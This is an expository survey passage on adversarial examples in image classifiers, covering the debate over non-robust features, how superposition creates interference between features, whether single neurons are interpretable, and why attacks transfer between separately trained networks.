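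The fixed rule is the stricter test. Under it, the visible content of a picture perfectly predicts the assigned label, so a network that relied on this content would call test cats deer. Ilyas and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the network gave the true class for 43.7% of test pictures and the next class in the list for only 16.2%. When they used a robust network to make the perturbations, the result reversed, with 5.8% for the true class and 65.5% for the next one. Perturbations made against a robust network evidently carried little that a new network could use, so the new network learned from the visible content.

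The online journal Distill invited other researchers to comment on these experiments. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently rewrote the code for the relabelling experiment and reproduced the effect. No attempt at replication failed. In 2026 Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule.

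### Could visible features explain the result?

Goh suspected that the new networks might be learning from faint traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the perturbation budget can move it by 0.1. With random labels, half the pictures under each label show cats and half show dogs, so the feature initially averages zero for both labels. Perturbing every picture towards its label shifts the average to +0.1 for "cat" and −0.1 for "dog". A network can learn this slight difference and then classify normal pictures correctly, because the feature has its full value of +1 or −1 in them.

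In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh estimated the size of this effect by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. Trained on the random-target set, it classified 23.5% of normal CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. This is a lower bound, since nonlinear robust features could leak more. With the fixed rule, accuracy was 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so Goh found no evidence of leakage there. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had created the fixed-rule set partly to deal with this problem. A cat still looks like a cat after a small perturbation, so its robust features are still evidence against the label "deer". The objection therefore weakens the 63.3% result but not the 43.7% result.

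*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) reports a similar effect without perturbing any pictures. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, had it label all 50,000 training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on those pictures and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothes as digits. A new network trained only on those pictures and labels classified 91% of real digits correctly.

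Wallace interpreted this as distillation, in which a new network trains on an old one's answers and so recovers what the old one learned. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accepted the description and argued that it supports their theory. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass as a frog, and the second network will learn the same association. This helps the second network classify normal pictures only because green backgrounds do predict frogs.

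The reply is right that the new network must be learning features that predict the label. But those features could be visible and fairly robust, such as a green background, so learning from wrong labels is not in itself evidence for non-robust features. The evidence for them comes from the fixed-rule experiment, where the visible content was tied to the wrong class and only a small perturbation matched the assigned class.

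### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

Even if non-robust features exist, some adversarial examples may not depend on them. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to make such examples. The method uses the network under attack and ten others trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Each step of the attack lowers the sum of two losses:

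loss of the attacked network on the target class + average loss of the other ten on the true class

The first term pushes the attacked network towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the right one. A pattern that really predicts the target class would probably affect the other networks too, so the second term discourages perturbations that introduce such patterns.

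With an L∞ budget of 8/255, the attack made the network choose the target class 98.6% of the time. A newly trained network chose that class for only 0.8% of the same pictures, compared with 52.1% of pictures made with ordinary PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. Accuracy on normal test pictures was 2.5% for a network trained on the new attack's pictures and 23.7% for one trained on ordinary PGD pictures. The network trained on the new attack's pictures had learned their visible content instead of the perturbations, and gave the next class in the list for 75.9% of the test pictures.

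Nakkiran also built a task that has no fragile features by any reasonable definition. Every picture is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule based on overall brightness can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 (black) to +1 (white). But when Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test picture. The network had bent its decision boundary around the mislabelled examples. After a single pass through the data, before it had memorised the mislabelled examples, the network was still robust.

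Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing faults such as overfitting would not eliminate them all. They added that a perturbation that fools only one network, and from which a new network learns nothing, fits their theory well, because it attributes attacks that work across networks to shared features.

Nakkiran's results also qualify the claim that networks can learn more from non-robust features than from visible ones, because the outcome depends on the set-up. With ordinary PGD at an L∞ budget of 8/255, the new network followed the visible content on 40.4% of test pictures and the true class on 23.7%. Ilyas and colleagues had found the opposite order with an L2 budget.

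Nakkiran also called the definition of useful, non-robust features vacuous, because for any robust feature one can write down a non-robust one that takes the same values on all the real data. Goh gave an example that mixes a robust, useful feature with a useless one that is easy to move. For instance, an equal-weight mixture of the coarse measurement from before and the rescaled average of 1,000 measurements of pure noise has a usefulness of 0.57, all of it from the coarse measurement. A shift of 0.2 can lower the mixture's value by 4.6, almost entirely through the noise, so the definition classes the mixture as useful and non-robust even though its useful part is robust. Engstrom and colleagues conceded the point about the definition but argued that such mixtures can't explain their fixed-rule experiment. If they did, they said, the perturbation would have moved only the useless part, and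 the new network would have learned to associate the useful part with the wrong class.

### Hidden patterns or fragments of visible ones?

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argued in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, though the name may suggest a statistical accident unrelated to the object. The texture of a dog's nose helps predict a dog, but a small perturbation can change it much more easily than the shape of the whole dog.

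To test this, they trained a network on relabelled pictures, in which only non-robust features should be useful, and tested it on robustified pictures, in which only robust features should be. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the network should do no better than guessing. After training with random targets, it scored 21% to 23% on robustified CIFAR-10 pictures and 24% to 31% on robustified pictures from the nine ImageNet groups. When the targets followed a fixed rule instead, to exclude leakage, it scored 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and 22% to 24% on ImageNet.

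The fixed-rule result on CIFAR-10 is barely above the 10% expected from guessing, but the ImageNet result is about twice the expected 11%. Both results assume that robustified pictures contain only robust features, but Crawford and colleagues later found that such pictures still contain non-robust ones, which could account for some or all of the accuracy above chance. Entanglement is plausible and would explain why the two kinds of feature are so hard to separate, but this test can't distinguish it from the effect of the remaining non-robust features.

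### Useful for what?

Li and colleagues questioned whether non-robust features are useful in any broad sense. They built robustified and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and trained networks on each in four ways. One was supervised classification, which uses labels. The other three learn from pictures alone: contrastive learning makes different crops of the same picture have similar representations, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion models remove added noise. After training, they fitted a linear readout to each network's representation and calculated

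relative usefulness = accuracy after training on the altered pictures / accuracy after training on normal pictures

The lowest of the four values was 0.791 for the robustified pictures and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. Non-robust features taken from a supervised network worked well in supervised learning but poorly with other training methods. Similarly, a set built from the non-robust features of a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy with contrastive learning and 18.7% with supervised learning. Li and colleagues concluded that these features are shortcuts tied to a particular way of training, and that a real feature should be useful however a network is trained.

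That is a stricter standard than the one Ilyas and colleagues set, which requires only that a feature be correlated with the label. Some of the gap is also expected given the design. Each non-robust picture shows one randomly chosen object and carries a faint pattern from another, and the label matches the pattern. A supervised network is trained to predict the labels, so learning the pattern reduces its training error. A network trained to fill in missing patches learns mostly about the visible object, which is unrelated to the label. A low score shows that such methods pick up little of the pattern, but the pattern may still predict the label. The finding limits the original claim, because it suggests that the non-robust features a network uses depend on its training objective as well as on the data.

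### Separating the two kinds of adversarial example

Nakkiran showed that adversarial examples without useful features can be made on purpose. Crawford and colleagues measured how often an ordinary attack produces them. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and compared the copies' average answer before and after the perturbation:

score = change in the copies' answer / typical difference between normal pictures of the two classes

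Both quantities are Jensen–Shannon distances, which measure how much two lists of probabilities differ. A score near 1 means that the copies respond to the perturbed picture as they would to a picture from another class, which suggests that the perturbation changed a feature they share. A score near 0 means that the perturbation fooled only the attacked network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug. The table gives their results for PGD against an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with scores below 0.10 counted as bugs.

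| L∞ budget | Robust accuracy | Bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Most successful attacks at the smallest budget exploited quirks of one network, while nearly all of those at 8/255 changed shared features. Attacks that exploit one network's quirks still exist at 8/255, and Nakkiran found them for almost every picture by looking for them. Ordinary PGD follows the steepest slope of the loss, which usually changes shared features once the budget is large enough.

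Two further tests suggest that the distinction is real. Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training to adversarial images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while those made with Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time. The second test showed that a training method can reduce one weakness without reducing the other. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly, cut the share of bugs at a budget of 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average L2 change needed to alter shared features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

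The score treats whatever the copies share as a feature of the data, but all five networks have the same architecture and might share a flaw that comes from it. Crawford and colleagues describe bugs and features as the ends of a continuous range, so the exact percentages depend on the cut-off.

### How much of the thesis survives

The central claim still holds that normal pictures contain patterns that predict the label, that networks learn these patterns, and that small changes to a picture can make the patterns mislead the network. The fixed-rule experiment supports it best, since leakage of robust features can't explain the result and several researchers have reproduced it. The title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* is too strong, because some adversarial examples depend on faults in a single network. It is more accurate for ordinary PGD attacks at common perturbation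 sizes than for very small or specially designed perturbations. The claim that robust features can be isolated in a training set has held up least well.

Networks trained end to end are therefore vulnerable partly for the same reason they are accurate. A network that learns from every pixel can combine faint signals that no designer would have thought to measure, and an attacker can change all of those signals at once.

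*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports useful non-robust features in medical images. It adapts the definition to several classes by calling a feature non-robust if a tiny perturbation makes it correlate with a different class. *Natural Jammers* (2026) finds that non-robust features can also mislead standard networks on unmodified photographs, and it identifies a set of test photographs on which robust networks do better than standard ones.

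## How overlapping features inside a network create weaknesses

A non-robust feature is fragile because it is a faint pattern in the data that predicts the label but that a small change can reverse. The way a network stores its features can also create weaknesses. If a layer represents more features than it has numbers to store them in, the features have to share those numbers, and changing one feature disturbs the readings of others. An attacker can then greatly shift the reading of one feature by making small changes to many others, while barely changing the feature itself.

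### Storing more features than dimensions

Suppose a layer's representation h is a list of d numbers. Many researchers think of each feature as a direction in this d-dimensional space. If feature i has the value aᵢ on some input, and its direction vᵢ has length 1, then

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

To read feature j, a later layer multiplies h by vⱼ and adds up the products:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summing over every i except j

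The overlap vⱼ · vᵢ is the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 0 if they are perpendicular, 1 if they are the same and −1 if they are opposite. When all the directions are perpendicular, the sum is zero and the reading is exact. But a space of d dimensions can have at most d perpendicular directions. Superposition means storing more than d features in that space, and the sum in the formula is the resulting interference.

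Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built small networks to find out when training produces superposition. Each network received a list of feature values x, compressed it into fewer numbers, and had to rebuild the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, b holds one learned constant per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The researchers varied how often each feature was zero, because most features in real data are absent most of the time. For example, few places in a photograph contain a dog's head.

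When the network had two dimensions for five features that were never zero, it stored the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

A comparison of costs explains the change. Without the ReLU, and with equally important features whose directions may have any length, the loss is roughly

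Σ (1 − |vᵢ|²)² + Σ (vᵢ · vⱼ)²

where the second sum counts every pair of different features in both orders. The first part penalises missing features and the second penalises interference. Storing two features and dropping three costs 3. In a pentagon of unit-length directions, neighbours overlap by cos 72° = 0.31 and the others by cos 144° = −0.81, so the interference costs 7.5. Shortening the directions brings the total down to 3 at best, so a linear network gains nothing from the pentagon. With the ReLU and only one feature active, negative interference disappears, and the cost falls to about 0.95. A negative b can reduce it further by cancelling small positive readings.

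This protection works only if few features are active together. With b = −0.31, one fully active feature creates no false signal in its neighbours. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are fully active, its reading is 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31. If each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, both neighbours are active only 1% of the time. Errors this rare have little effect on the network's average performance, but an attacker can choose inputs that cause them.

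### A hundred features in twenty dimensions

The squared components of a unit-length feature direction add up to 1, so those of 100 such directions add up to 100. If the directions are spread evenly in 20 dimensions, each axis gets an equal share, 100/20 = 5. This holds for any choice of axes, including one with an axis along feature j, so the squared overlaps of feature j with all 100 features sum to 5. Its overlap with itself contributes 1 and the other 99 contribute 4, so a typical overlap with another feature is √(4/99), or about 0.2 in size.

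If an attacker changes the feature values by δ₁, …, δ₁₀₀, the readout of feature j shifts by

Σ (vⱼ · vᵢ) δᵢ

Suppose the change can have an L2 length of at most ε. Without overlap, the best the attacker can do is change feature j itself, which shifts its readout by ε. With overlap, the best choice makes each δᵢ proportional to the overlap vⱼ · vᵢ, and the shift is

ε · √5 ≈ 2.24 ε

For ε = 0.1, this attack changes feature j by 0.045 and a typical other feature by 0.009, but it changes the readout by 0.224. The 99 other features account for four fifths of that change. In general, the attack changes the readout by ε√(n/d), so its effect grows with n/d, the number of features per dimension.

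Random changes also have 2.24 times their usual effect, but their usual effect is small. A random change of length 0.1 typically shifts the readout by about 0.02. With an L∞ budget, the factor could be much larger than 2.24, but at most 1 + √(99 × 4), or about 21. This is Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, with overlaps in place of weights.

The calculation ignores the nonlinearity and the bias. If feature j is absent and its bias is −0.3, a shift of 0.224 leaves its output at zero. If the feature is already well above the threshold, the whole shift passes through. The calculation also assumes the attacker can set feature values directly, whereas a real attacker changes pixels, which affect the features only through the earlier layers.

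### Toy networks under attack

Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks by changing inputs by up to 10% of the average input length. Gradient descent had trouble finding attacks because the ReLUs were at zero most of the time, much like the flat scores Biggio and colleagues found in malware detectors. Elhage and colleagues instead used the overlaps between features to calculate the best attack on each feature, then used the most harmful one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. This roughly matches the formula, because the networks train on squared error and the formula gives a squared shift of 5ε² for five features per dimension.

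When features are sparse, superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited training data, so a perfectly trained network would still be open to attack. However, Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis went further and suggested that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. Both worked at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, as in the example above, and varied how often the features were active, from always to 10% of the time. They attacked each network by adding a little noise and taking one gradient step. Networks with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable.

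The one exception was that vulnerability dropped when the features formed opposite pairs. Each feature then overlaps with only one other, and negatively, so the ReLU can remove much of the interference. A network's vulnerability therefore depends on how its features are arranged as well as on the amount of superposition.

Changing how often features are active also changes the data, which makes the networks harder to compare. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make sparse networks look safer than they are, because fewer ReLUs let a change through. They also ran the experiment in reverse, keeping the data the same and adversarially training networks on an even mix of normal and attacked examples. These networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined closely, average interference was about twice as high in the one trained without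 attacked examples.

An ordinary network is harder to study because nobody has a list of its true features or a way to set its level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis therefore used an indirect measure on ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rebuild a representation from a few directions chosen from a large learned set. More superposition should make a representation harder to rebuild. They compared an ordinary ResNet18 with three adversarially trained at increasing L2 budgets. For a given number of directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the representations of the more robust networks more accurately.

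Adversarial training might also explain this result by concentrating a network's representations in fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to rebuild whether or not their features overlap. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation than reduced superposition. Even if robust networks do have less superposition, that doesn't mean the reduction made them robust.

They also counted how many of the autoencoder's directions were active for each picture. In the network's last stage, pictures altered by PGD activated 351 on average, compared with 126 for normal pictures. That fits an attack that nudges many features at once. But pictures altered by FGSM activated only 128. The autoencoders had also been trained on normal pictures, so altered ones might activate extra directions simply because they are unfamiliar.

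### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

If attacks exploit interference, the changes they make should be predictable from the overlaps between features. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a classification task, which is closer to the usual setting than rebuilding a list of numbers. Each input holds evidence for k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input into m numbers, where m is less than k, and then computes a score for each class. Because the correct label follows from a simple sum, the researchers could recompute it after an attack and count only the attacks that changed the network's answer but left the correct label the same.

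If W converts the input to the representation and wₛ and wₜ are the readout directions of the current and target classes, the most effective change with a limited L2 length is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

In this task, each piece of evidence has a column in W that points roughly the same way as its class's readout direction. The attack therefore raises the evidence for any class whose readout direction lies along wₜ − wₛ and lowers it for any class whose direction points the other way, even if the class has nothing to do with the mistake.

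An example from the paper uses three classes in two dimensions. Classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the attack tries to turn class 1 into class 2, so it moves along wₜ − wₛ = (−1, 1). If class 3 points along (1, 1)/√2, its overlap with the attack is zero, and the attack does not change the evidence for it. If class 3 points along (1, −1)/√2, the overlap is −1.41, and the attack lowers the evidence for class 3 more than it changes the evidence for either other class. Both networks have three classes in two dimensions, so the difference comes only from how the classes are arranged.

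The changes that PGD found closely matched the formula. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the output left the averages for the two larger sizes at 0.96 and 0.92.

This match is weak evidence because PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, so a close match is almost guaranteed. The experiments that changed the amount of superposition are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular class directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In networks with two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% with two classes to 75.8% with four, 31.0% with six and 11.1% with eight. When the researchers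 forced one class to stay perpendicular to the others, attacks among the remaining classes did not change the evidence for that class.

Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, image networks that process a picture as a sequence of patches. They inserted a narrow layer just before the readout and trained the networks on four sets of photographs. For each successful attack, they used the overlaps between readout directions to predict how much it would push the picture towards or away from every other class. They compared this prediction with the push measured at the pixels, leaving out the source and target classes because those would match automatically. In one attack that changed the network's classification from "truck" to "car", the perturbation also pushed the picture towards "ship" and away from "horse".

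The table gives their results for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The attacks used an L∞ budget of 2/255, and the average overlap ignores signs.

| Dimensions before the readout | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of predicted and measured pushes | Normal accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
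| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

In a narrow layer, the overlaps predict the side effects of an attack very well, even though the pixels pass through 12 layers first. The low normal accuracy of the narrowest networks does not explain this, because a ResNet-50 with two dimensions before the readout was 94.5% accurate and the correlation between overlaps and side effects was still 0.80.

Going from two to ten dimensions removed most of the overlap between classes, but robust accuracy (last column) rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Of the pictures each network normally got right, about 20% were still classified correctly under attack with two dimensions, and about 15% with ten. In the toy networks, by contrast, giving every class its own dimension stopped the attacks altogether. Overlap between classes in the last layer therefore shapes attacks on these image networks, but it can't be the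 main reason they succeed. Interference in earlier layers might be the main reason, since widening the last layer does not remove it.

Stevinson and colleagues interpret the same results differently. Accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the layer widened, along with normal accuracy. Robust accuracy did not follow this pattern, so they conclude that adversarial vulnerability is not just a general weakness of small networks. That conclusion seems right, but it does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

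A routine training choice can also narrow a network's representation, even if nobody designed it to be narrow, and crowd the class directions together. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers without the extra layer, at increasing levels of weight decay, a standard setting that keeps weights small. The representation has 384 numbers, but with weak weight decay, 29 dimensions captured 95% of its variation, and the correlation between predicted and measured pushes was 0.14. With the strongest weight decay, six dimensions captured that much, and the correlation was 0.79.

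The paper claims that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples, not that it is necessary, and simpler cases from earlier work show that it isn't. The linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell threes from sevens has a single readout direction, so no other feature can interfere with it, yet it misclassified almost every attacked digit. The classifier with a thousand faint measurements can also be fooled without superposition.

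### Which features does adversarial training drop?

Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training reduces superposition but did not explain why. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer features to fit into the same space.

Elimadi used the same toy networks, again with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and first confirmed that adversarial training made them drop more features. The dropped features tended to interfere with others more than the kept ones did. To decide in advance which features would be fragile, Elimadi then multiplied the values of 30 features by 6.0 and those of the other 70 by 0.2, and trained networks at four levels of sparsity. At every level, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the two highest levels, the ordinary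 network kept all 100.

The experiment makes it very easy to choose to drop the weak features, though. The attack budget was 10% of the average input length. With features active 10% of the time, that comes to roughly 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attacker could erase or fake any weak feature and have most of the budget left. Dropping these features also adds little error, because a feature 30 times smaller contributes about 900 times less to a squared error. With real images, however, dropping non-robust features lowers accuracy.

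The task also has no labels, since the network only has to reproduce its input. "Non-robust" therefore means weak here, while Ilyas and colleagues define it by a feature's correlation with a label under attack. Elimadi acknowledges that the match is approximate.

If the explanation carries over to real networks, adversarial training would make ResNet18 robust by removing non-robust features, and superposition would fall as a side effect. Because both would decrease together, the ResNet18 result would not show which of them makes networks fragile.

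### Single neurons that turn out to be readable

Elhage and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why a neuron, one of the units in a layer, often seems to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation became superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons has to use each neuron for several features. In late 2026 several researchers challenged this explanation.

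Nick Cammarata of Goodfire helped find the evidence that first suggested superposition in image networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay he presents as a working hypothesis, he argues that he and others misread that evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, had seemed interpretable. With an improved architecture but the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things.

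Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, a language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By a preliminary estimate, about 90% of these have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These shares depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, came to a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

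These findings conflict with the idea that networks pack unrelated features into single neurons, but they are compatible with overlapping directions, which attacks exploit. In a transformer, every layer reads from and adds to one shared list of numbers, called the residual stream. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to this list. The vision transformer that Stevinson and colleagues used has 18,432 neurons (12 layers of 1,536) but only 384 numbers in its residual stream, so the neurons' vectors can't all be perpendicular, even if each neuron has a clear meaning.

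The readout can have the same problem when it has more outputs than inputs. ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scores more than 128,000 possible tokens from 4,096 numbers. AlexNet used 4,096 numbers for 1,000 classes, so its class directions could all be perpendicular.

The pentagon shows that readable units and interference can coexist. With b = −0.31, each of the five outputs responds to exactly one feature as long as only one is active. Someone who studied these outputs on typical inputs would conclude that each responds only to its own feature. An attacker could still produce a false reading by activating two neighbours together.

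Something similar could happen in a large model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in part of a language model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. So the model hardly needs its weak activations on ordinary text. But interference would appear mostly in them, and an attack could add many of them together. Measurements on ordinary text can't show whether that happens. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), adds that larger models need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest, which leaves more room for interference between neurons that are active together.

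The neuron findings weaken the case for superposition as the main cause of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis describe attacks that work through unrelated features whose directions overlap. If networks mostly group related things, there may be fewer such features than Gorton and Lewis suppose. The vision transformer results also suggest this, because the models' class directions partly followed similarity of meaning, with "cat" close to "dog".

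Cammarata's two kinds of InceptionV1 would allow a more direct test. They are the same size and were trained on the same data, but the neurons in one are far more readable. If packing unrelated features together is a large part of what makes image networks fragile, the more readable version should be clearly harder to attack, though its other architectural changes could also affect the result.

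## Why separately trained models share weaknesses

Most of the attacks described so far use the gradient of the target network, so the attacker needs a copy of that network. A company can deny attackers a copy by keeping its weights secret, but they can still train or download a similar network, build the attack on that, and try it on the secret one. When an attack built on one model succeeds against a different model, this is called transfer.

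Attacks made for one network often work on another. In Nakkiran's experiments, for example, ordinary PGD attacks worked about half the time on a newly trained network. Attacks also transfer between different architectures and between networks trained on different samples of data, which suggests that each network's weaknesses are not accidents of its own training.

### Similar data, similar features

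Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that a small change can reverse. Networks that learn from similar data are likely to learn many of the same patterns, so a change that reverses one misleads every network that learned it.

The task with a thousand faint measurements, each 0.1 · y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, illustrates this. Suppose two people each collect N examples of their own and build a simple classifier, which weights every measurement by its average agreement with the label. Each weight is then 0.1 plus an error of about 1/√N, and the two classifiers' errors are unrelated. The cosine similarity between their lists of weights is about

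0.1² / (0.1² + 1/N)

An attacker with an L2 budget does the most harm by changing the input along the attacked classifier's weights. The same change also affects the other classifier, and this cosine gives its effect as a share of the worst possible effect on that classifier. The share is 50% when each classifier is trained on 100 examples and 99% when each is trained on 10,000. The classifiers share a weakness, despite having no examples in common, because both have estimated the same pattern and their weights differ only by estimation error.

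Ilyas and colleagues tested the explanation on pictures with their fixed-rule training set, in which only a small perturbation made against a ResNet-50 matches the assigned label. They trained five architectures on this set and measured each one's accuracy on normal test pictures. They also measured how often adversarial examples made against the ResNet-50 fooled networks of each architecture that had been trained on normal data. The architectures that learned more from the perturbations, as measured by test accuracy, were also fooled more often.

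Five architectures is a small sample, and a general resemblance to ResNet-50 could raise both numbers. However, a ResNet-50 quirk unrelated to the classes could not have improved accuracy on normal pictures, so the architectures must have learned some of the useful features that ResNet-50 uses. Nakkiran's specially designed perturbations also fit the explanation, since they hardly transferred and a network trained on them learned almost nothing about the true classes.

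### Similar data, similar geometry

Stevinson and colleagues offer another explanation, based on superposition. They propose that similar data lead networks to arrange their overlapping features in similar ways, so a change that exploits the overlaps in one network also exploits them in another.

They tested this with small networks that had to fit, for example, seven classes into two dimensions. They compared 45 pairs of networks with different random starting weights in each of three conditions, which varied in how often evidence for different classes appeared together.

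| Evidence for different classes | Arrangement of the class directions | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| appears independently | varies from network to network | 5% |
| appears in fixed pairs | paired features perpendicular, the rest free | 33% |
| appears together for neighbours in a fixed cycle | same order around the circle in every network | 98% |

If evidence for two classes often appears together, an overlap between their directions causes frequent errors, so training moves the directions apart. When the evidence for each class appears independently, many arrangements work about equally well. There are 360 ways to order seven directions around a circle, not counting rotations and mirror images, so two networks are unlikely to end up with the same one.

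Rotating all the directions together doesn't change how well an attack on the input works, because the best attack depends only on the overlaps between directions, and these stay the same. But an attack can be weaker on a network whose directions overlap differently. In the three-class example from the previous section, classes 1 and 2 point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and class 3 can point along (1, −1)/√2 or (1, 1)/√2. An attack of length 1 built on the network with the first arrangement changes the difference between the scores of classes 1 and 2 by 2. The same attack changes that difference by only 1 in the second network, where an attack designed for that network would change it by 1.41. Half of the transferred attack's squared length goes to evidence for class 3, which has no effect on that difference in the second network.

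The 5% result shows that similar data are not always enough for transfer. Those networks had the same architecture and learned the same task from the same kind of data, yet almost every attack made for one network failed on another. The task contained no fragile patterns for the networks to share, because its label follows from a simple sum of the evidence. The attacks instead exploited each network's own way of storing the classes.

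Real photographs seem to restrict the arrangement much more. When Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers from different starting weights, the patterns of overlap between class directions were very similar, with correlations between networks of 0.80 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.9 on a version with 100 classes. The explanation requires this similarity. But the same experiments showed that overlap in the last layer accounts for little of these networks' overall vulnerability, so it probably accounts for only part of the transfer between them.

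### Changes to the input and changes inside a network

Two networks can share every weakness at the input while their representations look quite different. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proved this for a simple case. One network computes a representation h(x) and a score w · h(x). Another rotates the representation and the readout by the same matrix R:

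h′(x) = R h(x) and w′ = R w

Applying the same rotation to two vectors leaves their dot product unchanged, so w′ · h′(x) equals w · h(x) for every input x. The two networks therefore compute the same function, and any change to the input has the same effect on both outputs.

A change added directly to the representation, however, can affect one model's score without affecting that of a rotated copy. Suppose h(x) = (2, 5) and w = (1, 0), which gives a score of 2. Adding (−3, 0) to the representation lowers the score to −1. A copy rotated by 90 degrees has h′(x) = (−5, 2) and w′ = (0, 1), so its score is also 2. Adding the same (−3, 0) to its representation gives (−8, 2), and the score is still 2.

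Gupta and colleagues worked out what happens for a random rotation in d dimensions. They took the internal change with a given L2 length that does most harm to one network, applied it to the rotated copy, and compared the effects. The transferred effect helps the attacker half the time and hinders the attacker the other half. Its average size, as a share of the original effect, is approximately

√(2 / (π · d))

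With 512 dimensions, this is 3.5%. By their bound, the chance of transferring at least 20% of the effect in either direction is less than 1 in 13,000.

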